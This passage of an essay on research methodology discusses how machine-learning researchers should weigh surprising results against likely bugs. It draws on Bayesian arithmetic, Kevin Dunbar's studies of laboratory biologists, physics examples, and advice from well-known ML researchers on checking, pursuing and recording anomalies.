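|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
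| 1 | 47.5 | 190 | 20% |
| 2 | 45.1 | 38 | 54% |
| 3 | 42.9 | 7.6 | 85% |

An anomaly that passes one check is still probably an error. Three checks remove more than 99% of the errors, but also about 7 of the 50 real effects.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{error} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{error})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{error})}.$$

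The odds that an anomaly is real start at 1 to 19, and each passed check multiplies them by $0.95/0.20 = 4.75$. The first passed check therefore raises the probability from 5% to 20%, so a researcher with good reason to start at 20% needs one fewer passed check to reach the same confidence.

A rerun with a new seed is much weaker evidence, because most bugs recur. If 95% of real effects and 90% of errors pass it, a real effect is only 1.06 times as likely to pass as an error, and the chance that the anomaly is real goes from 5% to 5.3%. Even ten such reruns would raise it only to about 8%. The value of a check depends on which errors are likely. If flukes were the only possible errors, and one in ten recurred, a single rerun would raise the chance from 5% to 33%.

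A failed check is stronger evidence against an anomaly when real effects rarely fail that check. In the table, real effects fail only 5% of the time, so an anomaly that fails the first check has a 0.3% chance of being real. But real effects are often limited to certain models. Suppose that half of the real effects and 10% of the errors carry over to another model family. Passing a test on that family raises the chance that an anomaly is real from 5% to 21%, but failing lowers it only to 2.8%.

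The table also assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that an error that has passed one check is no more likely than any other error to pass the next. This assumption is often wrong. Suppose the gull researcher tries another measure, another architecture and new training photographs, but each time uses the same evaluation script, which loads the wrong test photographs. The error could pass all three checks for the same reason.

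Suppose an error that has passed one check has an 80% chance of passing each later one. An anomaly that passes three checks then has a 26% chance of being real, but a researcher who treats the checks as independent will believe the chance is 85%. Choosing checks that have as little in common as possible is therefore better than repeating a convenient one.

Physics has a well-known case of the same mistake. In 2011, the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had arrived tens of nanoseconds early and so seemed to have travelled faster than light. Siegel recounts in *What do unexpected experimental results actually tell us?* that the result was 6.8 standard deviations from the expected value. Chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a hundred billion tries. But the cause was a loose cable, and timing more neutrinos through that cable would not have exposed it. ICARUS, another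 experiment using the same setup, failed to confirm the result, and the OPERA team eventually found the fault.

Chance can also mislead independent teams. At the Large Hadron Collider, the ATLAS and CMS teams both saw more events than expected at an energy of about 750 GeV in their 2015 data. Some physicists hoped for a new particle, but Siegel reports that the excess disappeared with more data. The teams' agreement made a bug in either team's code an unlikely explanation, but it did not rule out a fluke. Because physicists search many energies, they should expect an occasional coincidence like this, and they normally require an excess of five standard deviations before claiming a discovery.

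### What biologists did with unexpected results

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded how working scientists handled anomalies, though in biology, not machine learning. His paper *How scientists think* says he chose four leading laboratories at a large American university and spent a year in them. *The Biology Of Physics*, his later summary, describes them as three molecular biology laboratories and one immunology laboratory.

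He found that weekly lab meetings gave a more accurate record than interviews, notebooks or papers, because the scientists often couldn't remember how an idea had developed. Before each meeting, he interviewed the presenter about current hypotheses and what the data meant. He recorded the meeting and interviewed the presenter again afterwards. Transcribers with a background in molecular biology typed up the recordings, and coders classified the statements.

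Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 meetings, four from each of three molecular biology laboratories. The scientists reported 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 of them (53%) contradicted their predictions. They followed up 154 of these unexpected results, using the same method, a modified one, or similar controls in other experiments. The surprising result recurred in 84 cases.

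| | Results | Scientists blamed the method | Scientists offered a theoretical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the surprise first appeared | 223 | 196 (88%) | 27 (12%) |
| After it recurred | 84 | 33 (39%) | 51 (61%) |

Scientists who blamed the method usually looked for a mistake, such as a wrong incubation temperature. The interviews suggested that they did this first because they knew how common such mistakes were. They changed their minds when they saw the surprise again. According to Times Higher Education, Dunbar said in a talk that he never saw scientists propose a theory because of one unexpected finding. This fits the general pattern, although the 27 immediate theoretical explanations suggest that they sometimes came close to doing so.

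These counts show what persuaded the scientists, but Fugelsang and colleagues don't report how many of the 51 theoretical explanations held up in later work.

In an experiment from the same paper, 32 participants showed a similar pattern. They read either a plausible or an implausible account of how a red pill might make patients happy, then saw evidence about whether it did. When the account was implausible, they at first gave too little weight to strong evidence that the pill worked, but they gave it more weight as the number of patients rose from 10 to 40. They needed more cases to accept that a pill with an implausible account worked than to accept that one with a plausible account did little. The participants had no reputation or theory of their own to protect, so those motives can't be the only reason for the initial doubt.

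*How Scientists Reason* (Baker, 1994), a master's thesis that Dunbar supervised, gives a different impression. Baker analysed four meetings of the immunology laboratory and classified 255 passages of reasoning about unexpected results. The scientists were building theory in 161 of them and trying to explain the result away in only 18. Part of the difference arises because Fugelsang and colleagues counted how scientists first explained each result, while Baker counted every passage, and a few results attracted most of the discussion. She had also chosen one of the two presenters because an important discovery occurred at one of his meetings.

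The share of surprises also depends on how one counts them. Baker found 27 unexpected results, 22 expected ones and 21 that she could not classify. Dunbar gives 18, 22 and 30 for what appear to be the same four meetings. The nine results that only Baker counted as unexpected are probably the nine for which she could identify no prior hypothesis. Among the classified results, 55% were surprises by her count and 45% by his. "Over half" is therefore correct for the larger study but not for every way of counting the smaller one.

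### How far the comparison holds

The main difference between the fields is that repeating an experiment exposes more mistakes in biology than in machine learning. A biologist prepares new solutions and grows new cells each time, so a mistake such as a wrong temperature will often not recur. A bug usually will, because a machine learning researcher who only changes the seed runs the same code again. The biologists had good reason to take a surprise more seriously once it recurred, but a machine learning researcher who does so on that evidence will mistake too many bugs for real anomalies.

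The figure of 53% may not apply to deep learning either. The scientists in these laboratories usually predicted each result, whereas someone who trains a network just to see how well it does may have only a vague expectation for the result to contradict. The data are also more than thirty years old and come from a few successful laboratories at one university.

Two of the biologists' habits would transfer easily to deep learning. One is including a "known standard" control, a case whose result they already know. The gull researcher could use her own code to train a well-known network on a well-known dataset. If she can't reproduce the published accuracy, she should suspect her program before looking for an explanation that involves gulls.

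Researchers can also present odd results to colleagues before building on them. In one meeting of an HIV laboratory, Dunbar counted 11 conclusions that a researcher drew from his data. Other members of the group narrowed, broadened, replaced or rejected 7 of them. A meeting like this takes an hour or two and can expose an assumption that the researcher has built into all of his own checks.

### When to stop checking

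A researcher can always run another check, so they need a way to decide when to stop. One way is to compare the time the next check would take with the time it might save. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gull researcher plans 20 weeks of further research that will be wasted if the jump is an error. One more check takes a week and catches 80% of errors.

If the jump has passed one check and has a 20% chance of being real, the next check saves an average of $0.80 \times 0.80 \times 20 = 12.8$ weeks. After three passed checks, another saves 2.4 weeks. After four, the jump has a 96% chance of being real, and a fifth check would save only about 0.6 weeks, which is less time than the check takes. It would also have a nearly 5% chance of rejecting a real effect. A fifth check would be worthwhile if she planned a full year of research or expected other groups to build on her result.

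A researcher should decide which checks to run before she sees their results. Suppose she tries five independent measures and reports the effect if any one shows it. An error with a 20% chance of passing each measure has a 67% chance ($1-0.8^5$) of passing at least one. In a commentary on biomedical research, Button names this kind of undisclosed flexibility as one reason so many published findings are false positives.

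It is also a mistake to stop checking as soon as the result looks right. Fugelsang and colleagues found that when a result matched the prediction, the scientists they studied typically moved on to the next experiment. If bugs are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, a researcher who looks for them only when a score is disappointing will remove many of the bugs that hurt her method and keep most of those that help it.

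Sometimes the right decision is to stop without an explanation. The immunologists had 27 unexpected results in four meetings, and Baker points out that they could not have followed up all of them, because each follow-up would have produced more. They proposed new hypotheses for about half, including all six that contradicted a hypothesis and came from the main part of an experiment, but only 4 of the 11 that came from control conditions. Baker warns that neglecting the controls can be a mistake, because an unexpected result in a control may mean that the whole experiment went wrong.

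Dunbar also found that early in a project, scientists ignored a surprise if it concerned only an assumption they had made to get the experiment working, but paid attention if it contradicted a central belief of the field. Late in a project, they paid attention to both kinds. Ignoring the first kind early on is a sensible way to save time, but it can let a bug introduced at the start remain for months.

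Dunbar told Wired that scientists have to pick which anomalies to pursue, "but they often choose badly", according to the Foresight Institute's *Learning from science*. Some anomalies ended up in a notebook and were forgotten even after they had recurred several times. The Foresight Institute replies that most such anomalies are useless, for example because a particular brand of filter paper reacts oddly with a particular protein. Both could be right, since a researcher can't easily tell in advance which anomalies will be useful.

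### Records and predictions

An anomaly that nobody has time to investigate can still be useful later if the researcher keeps the right records. To repeat the run, someone needs the exact code (including any changes made that day), the settings, the seed, the library versions, the type of hardware and the number format. They also need the data exactly as it was when the run took place. If the gull researcher adds photographs to a folder every week, you can't tell from the folder's name which photographs the run used.

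Other records let researchers ask new questions without repeating the run. They can score saved answers to each test example with a different measure, and use saved copies of the network from different points in training to look for a gradual change beneath a sudden one. For a language model, the exact prompt also matters, including any template around the question. These files can be large, so a reasonable compromise is to save a few copies of the network at regular intervals, along with its outputs for a fixed set of examples each time.

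Researchers cannot recreate a record of what they expected once they have seen the results. Dunbar knew what the scientists he studied had expected only because he had asked them before their meetings. Without such a record, an anomaly can seem expected in hindsight. Researchers may also present an explanation they came up with afterwards as if the experiment had tested it. Button lists this among the practices that produce false positives.

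A useful prediction includes a size as well as a direction. In Baker's data, 8 of the 18 unexpected results for which the scientist had stated a hypothesis agreed with it and were surprising only in their size. In one case, a molecule protected an organism against radiation far more strongly than the researcher had expected. Someone who had written only that the molecule would protect the organism would have recorded a success and missed the surprise.

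The gull researcher could have written before the weekend: "Accuracy will be between 70% and 75% on Monday. If it is above 80%, I will look for test photographs in the training data before anything else." This note would show that 93% was an anomaly, even if she later misremembered what she had expected. She would also have chosen her first check before she had an exciting result that she might not want to question.

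## Advice to distrust surprises and advice to pursue them

Newcomers to machine learning get two pieces of advice about surprising results, often from the same person. One is to assume the result comes from a mistake, and the other is to look closer because it may be a discovery.

### What experienced researchers tell newcomers

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is a well-known advocate of distrusting surprises. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), he warns that training "fails silently" and recommends being thorough, defensive and even paranoid. He adds complexity one step at a time and predicts what each step will do. If a prediction fails, he investigates until he finds a problem. But he also advises training models for longer than seems sensible. He once accidentally left a model training over the winter break, and in January it was state of the art.

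*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes an eight-month attempt to reproduce work by OpenAI and DeepMind on training a program from human feedback. Rahtz concluded that researchers should always investigate confusion, by which he means seeing something they didn't expect. He would do this even in a prototype, where he is willing to leave ugly code alone.

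Neel Nanda, who led the work on how a network adds numbers on a circle, had supervised more than 20 papers when he wrote *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). He says that a good researcher is deeply sceptical of their own results, and that telling interesting anomalies from boring ones is also a skill. Ethan Perez, who supervises safety research inside and outside Anthropic, puts more weight on speed and learning. His *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) tells students that every experiment is a win if they learn something about the problem, even when the experiment didn't "work".

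In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman recommends choosing a goal and staying with it. He writes that researchers more often fail by switching problems too frequently than by switching too rarely. By contrast, when the emergent misalignment paper appeared, Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, wrote that noticing and investigating questions that come up during research should be normal practice. Janus thinks language models are so complex that people are bad at coming up with the most interesting questions in advance.

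All of this advice comes from experienced people describing what worked for them. None of them compares students who followed it with students who didn't.

### The argument for distrust

The case for distrust rests on three claims:

1. Most surprising results are errors.
2. Errors in deep learning are usually silent.
3. Building on a false result costs more than checking it.

If all three are true, a researcher should treat a surprising result as an error until she has checked it.

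Nobody seems to have counted how many surprising results in deep learning turn out to be errors. A rule of thumb among alignment researchers is that a shocking result in one's own experiment has an 80% chance of being an error, but this is a guess. Reiter (2025), in *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, cites a software engineering estimate of at least one bug per 100 lines, even in well-tested commercial code, and expects research code to be worse. By that standard, a 2,000-line experiment has more than 20 bugs. But many of them won't affect the result, so we can't infer from the bug rate what share of surprises are caused by bugs.

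Reiter also reports that ReproHum, a project on repeating published evaluations of language software, found many errors by looking for anomalies in the results, such as two systems with identical scores. This is evidence that anomalies can reveal errors, but it doesn't show how often they do. The closest figure comes from the biologists Dunbar studied, who saw just over half of their surprises again when they followed them up. In deep learning, however, bugs usually recur too, so a surprise that recurs may still be an error.

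The rate must also depend on the code. Suppose that 30% of runs on new code contain a bug serious enough to distort the result, compared with 2% on code that a group has used for years. Suppose also that such a bug produces a surprising result half the time, and that a correct run does so 2% of the time. For new code, the chance that a surprise comes from a bug is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.5}{0.30 \times 0.5 + 0.70 \times 0.02} \approx 0.91.$$

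For the mature code it is only 34%. With these invented numbers, the rule's 80% is slightly too low for a student's first project and far too high for an established setup. Mature code also becomes partly new whenever someone edits it.

The claim that errors are silent has much better support. Karpathy describes a programmer who adds mirrored copies of the training images but forgets to change the labels that depend on left and right. The network can still work fairly well because it can learn to recognize mirrored images and reverse its answers. In another of his examples, a programmer tries to limit the size of the gradient but limits the loss instead, so the most unusual examples no longer affect training.

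Karpathy says that a misconfigured network will usually just work "a bit worse", and a slightly disappointing score surprises nobody. A bug can also produce the result a researcher hoped for. Liu's *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety* gives the example of an evaluation script with a bug that makes a model look aligned when its safety training isn't working. A surprise is useful because it is one of the few signs of a silent bug. Since many such bugs cause no surprise, they are a reason to check every important result, including the expected ones.

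Rahtz found one of his bugs by questioning a good result. His network trained much better when he gave it the differences between successive video frames instead of the frames themselves. He was tempted to keep the new inputs, but the task was so simple that he couldn't see why they helped so much. Subtracting one frame from the next sets the unmoving background to zero, which made him suspect that his program was scaling the pixel values wrongly. Mistakes in scaling both the pixels and the rewards turned out to be why his training runs had been failing for a couple of months.

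Whether a check saves more time than it takes depends on the check. *My most common advice for junior researchers* (2026) recommends small concrete examples, such as running a path-finding program on a graph with four points. The author guesses that this would have caught about half of the bugs students brought to office hours in an introductory AI class. Such a test takes minutes. Rahtz's checks took much longer. Some of his runs took ten hours, and settings he had thought reliable worked only one time in three, so he had to run everything several times. He made faster progress once he started spending up to an hour, and sometimes days, thinking about possible causes before launching another run.

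False results also vary in how much harm they do. Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, says that it isn't too bad to believe something false for a while early in a project, provided the researcher moves fast and keeps trying to refute it. If an experiment takes ten minutes, a false lead might waste an afternoon.

The argument supports checking a surprise, not ignoring it, as a busy researcher may do after deciding that it is "probably a bug". Rahtz noticed that his program was gradually processing fewer frames per second but ignored it, and so missed a bug for several months. The slowdown wasn't a discovery, but he still needed to know its cause.

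### The argument for pursuit

People who advise pursuing surprises usually cite famous cases. Grokking, adversarial examples and emergent misalignment all began as anomalies, and the field would have lost these findings if the researchers had dismissed them. They conclude that researchers should spend time on anomalies.

People remember these cases because they succeeded. The cases show how some important findings began, but a researcher looking at an odd graph wants to know how often an anomaly leads to an important finding. Suppose a field makes ten important findings a year, eight of which began as anomalies, and its researchers notice 100,000 anomalies in the same year. Although 80% of the important findings began as anomalies, only one anomaly in 12,500 led to one. The real numbers are unknown because hardly anyone records the anomalies that led to nothing.

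Karpathy's winter-break story has the same weakness. He doesn't name the model or the task, and nobody collects stories about models that were left training over a break and didn't improve. He uses the story to support a modest claim, that networks keep improving for an unintuitively long time, which he says is his general experience.

Karpathy's tip also resembles grokking less than it seems to. He is talking about people who stop a run when the loss on held-out examples levels off, but in the division experiment by Power's team, the test loss rose for a long time before it fell. Karpathy also recommends early stopping elsewhere in the recipe, so a student who followed both tips correctly would have stopped the division run long before the network generalized.

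Important work can also come from ignoring distractions. When DeepMind published its results on Atari games, many researchers switched to Q-learning, the method behind them. Schulman had already decided that it didn't suit his goal of teaching a simulated robot to run. He kept working on a different family of methods and developed TRPO and later PPO, the algorithms he is best known for. An earlier project of his gives some support to the advice to pursue surprises. While trying to make a robot tie knots, he ran into several unexpected subproblems, and his work on one of them, planning the robot's movements, became the project's most influential result. But he had to solve that problem to reach his goal, whereas pursuing an anomaly usually takes a researcher away from the original goal.

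The field also probably wouldn't have lost the findings. Several groups reported the double descent peak and had little influence, but Belkin's group arrived at the same curve from a different question. The neglect delayed the finding by decades but didn't prevent it. Another group might well have stumbled on emergent misalignment too, since so many people fine-tune language models, though this is speculation. However, rediscoveries are also a selected sample, because we wouldn't know about an effect that everyone ignored and nobody found again. And a researcher who dismisses an anomaly misses the discovery herself, even if someone else makes it ten years later. The premise is therefore more convincing as career advice than as a claim about what science would have missed.

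Janus's argument is better in one respect, because it doesn't depend on success stories. If researchers can't think of the best questions in advance, they will find some by investigating oddities. This seems right to the extent that language models are hard to predict. But that unpredictability also strengthens the case for distrust, because it is harder to recognize a bug when nobody knows how the model should behave.

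How much time an anomaly deserves depends on its chance of being real, $p$, the value of a real effect, $V$, and the cost of finding out, $c$. Looking into it is worthwhile if

$$pV > c.$$

If an anomaly has a 5% chance of being real and a day is enough to find out, the investigation is worthwhile only if a real effect would be worth more than 20 days of the researcher's normal work. Many real effects aren't worth that much, for instance a quirk of one model that nobody uses. For a five-minute look, the threshold is only 100 minutes of normal work. The argument for pursuit therefore justifies looking briefly at many anomalies and investigating very few at length. Choosing those few takes the kind of judgement that Nanda calls research taste.

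### Doubt first, then pursue

An obvious way to reconcile the two pieces of advice is to follow them in order. The researcher first tries to explain the anomaly as a bug, an artefact or a fluke, and then pursues it if those explanations fail.

Owain Evans's group, which found emergent misalignment, seems to both pursue surprises and distrust them. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* infers from the group's published work that some of its projects start from real quirks in language models, which the group investigates until it has a theory. It also reports that Evans considers it critical for results to be extremely clear and to rule out other explanations. The account of how the projects began is an outsider's guess, but it fits what Betley has said about the low self-ratings.

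The two pieces of advice conflict much less if researchers treat doubt and pursuit as stages, because both begin with the same step. Rahtz found a bug by pursuing his odd improvement, and he would have examined the same thing if he had been looking for bugs.

But that order is too simple, because a researcher often can't think of a good check until she has some idea of what the effect might be, and to form that idea she has to take the effect seriously for a while. Nanda puts exploration before hypothesis testing. He advises researchers who are exploring to run many quick experiments, follow their curiosity, and assume that the right explanation is probably one they haven't thought of yet. He warns that researchers who are too sceptical at this stage won't explore what a promising idea implies, which they need to do to design good experiments. He asks for more careful and quantitative work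 once they have specific hypotheses, and for the most demanding evidence in the write-up, which has to convince a sceptical outsider.

A more realistic procedure alternates between distrusting a surprise and pursuing it. The researcher spends a few minutes looking for obvious errors and perhaps a day exploring, then runs harder checks based on what she found. Each time the anomaly survives, she can justify spending more time on it. The discovery of emergent misalignment went roughly like this, since the team followed up the low self-ratings with simple questions and built most of its controls afterwards. The case for this procedure rests on the time each step takes and on this one example. Nobody appears to have tested it against a stricter or a looser one.

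### Where the two still conflict

Time for this procedure has to come from other work. Schulman suggests setting aside a fixed amount of time, such as one day a week, for new ideas outside one's main project, though he hasn't tried this himself. Suppose a researcher uses that day for anomalies, each takes a day to check, and 5% are real. In a 50-week year, she would spend a fifth of her working time to find two or three real effects, most of them probably minor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how valuable her main project is. A student may not be free to make that choice. When Perez describes what success looks like in his collaborators, he gives the speed of implementing ideas a weight of about 45%. Fast experiments make it easier to take a first look at an anomaly, but a student who wants to appear fast has little reason to spend two weeks on a strange control run.

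Deadlines make this worse. Suppose a researcher sees something odd a week before a conference deadline, and checking it properly would take two weeks and following it up even longer. Nanda recommends that his students start writing a month before the deadline, and he notes that writing often exposes missing experiments. He also thinks much less of a paper that doesn't acknowledge a key limitation. So if the anomaly is minor, the researcher can describe it in the paper as unexplained. If it could overturn the main result, describing it isn't enough, and she should probably miss the deadline.

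The two kinds of advice are hardest to reconcile when an effect vanishes after someone fixes the setup. Rahtz's program compared two video clips by passing each through the same network. He used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. For the comparison, the program should have switched off the same parts for both clips, but he found that it was switching off different ones. When he corrected this, training stopped working completely, although the network's predictions were as accurate as before.

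A researcher who distrusts surprises would discount the earlier success because it depended on a bug, while one who pursues them would want to know what the mismatched dropout was doing. It may have added useful noise, but this is a guess, since Rahtz doesn't offer an explanation. Schulman warns that an idea with real potential can appear not to work at all if a single detail is wrong. By the same reasoning, an effect that disappears after a correction could be an error or a real effect that needs the uncorrected setting.

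Ordinary good practice can also remove a phenomenon without anyone noticing. Karpathy's recipe includes more data, weight decay and early stopping, which are sensible ways to improve a network. But early stopping or more data can hide grokking, and regularization can hide double descent. That doesn't matter to the recipe's intended readers, who want to apply a network to a new problem, but a researcher who wants to understand how networks learn may miss an effect she should be studying. The two pieces of advice can't settle whether she should remove these effects, because that depends on what she wants from the network.

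### How advice loses its conditions

Most of these authors state when their advice applies, but those conditions are easily lost when the advice is summarized. About two weeks after Karpathy published his recipe, the GitHub user chicobentojr (2019) posted a list of its headings, titled *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*. One item is "adam is safe". Karpathy had written that he likes the optimizer Adam in the early stages of setting baselines because it tolerates a badly chosen learning rate. He added that for image networks, a well-tuned version of plain gradient descent almost always does slightly better.

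Karpathy also lists "fix random seed", because code is easier to debug when running it twice gives the same result. Someone who knew only the heading might use one seed for a whole project. With settings like Rahtz's, which worked one time in three, she would then conclude that her method either always works or never does.

The list is a reasonable memory aid for someone who has read the original, and it isn't evidence that anyone was misled. But people also pass the advice on in shortened forms. A reader of Perez's tips used GPT-4 to turn them into flashcards. In a comment on *How I Think About My Research Process*, another reader says they condense posts like it into standing instructions for AI models, and that it is too early to know how much this helps. MAIA, a student AI safety group at MIT, points newcomers to longer texts by including guides by Schulman, Nanda and Perez on its course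 reading list.

"Surprising results are usually bugs" leaves out that bugs are probably a much more common cause in new code, and that the researcher still has to find the bug. "Follow up anomalies" leaves out the quick checks that should come first and any limit on how long to continue. With these details added, the two pieces of advice mostly stop contradicting each other.

Shortened advice also can't be tailored to the person who hears it. Nanda warns that different people need different advice about priorities, because some researchers get stuck in rabbit holes and others never start anything. The same probably goes for anomalies. A student who is too quick to announce discoveries needs to hear about bugs, while one who dismisses every odd run as noise needs to hear about grokking. Nanda tells readers to focus on the advice that addresses their own weakness, but beginners may not know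 theirs yet.

### Working through an anomaly with a student

A supervisor can supply the missing conditions by working on a real anomaly with a student before either knows the answer. Suppose a student trains a small language model on English text, and the loss falls to 0.1 within an hour. The student is delighted, but the supervisor knows that a loss of 0.1 means the model typically gives the right next word-piece a probability of about 90%, and English isn't that predictable. She suspects a bug that Karpathy describes, in which an off-by-one error includes the word-piece to be predicted in the model's input.

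The supervisor could just say so, but the student will learn more by committing to a guess first. They could each write down the most likely cause, how probable they think it is, and what they would check. The supervisor can then show the student a test from Karpathy's recipe, in which they compute the gradient of the model's prediction for, say, the tenth word-piece with respect to each piece of the input. The gradient should be zero for the tenth piece and everything after it. If it isn't, the model is using text it is supposed to predict.

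If the test finds nothing, the session becomes more useful, because the student and supervisor have to decide whether to go on. The student sees which check the supervisor would try next and when she would give up. Nanda compares mentorship to "supervised data", meaning examples that come with the right answers. Perez advises students to learn to predict what their mentor would say about a result, and to bring a ranked list of next steps to meetings. He also asks for plots and tables, because a supervisor may notice something in them that the student didn't mention. For example, a student who only described the run above might say that training had gone well.

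Perez says a lot of evidence shows that close mentorship builds expertise quickly, but he cites no study of it. Supervisors can also be wrong, and Nanda points out that even a very senior researcher usually knows far less about the specific problem than the student does. If a supervisor's examples are all anomalies that led to papers, the student will also learn from a biased sample, the same selection effect that weakens the argument for pursuing anomalies.

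A group could correct for this by logging every anomaly its members discuss, along with each person's guess and the eventual verdict. If 40 out of 50 anomalies turned out to be errors, the group could estimate that 80% of the anomalies in its own code are errors, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. It could also use the log to check how accurate each person's guesses were.
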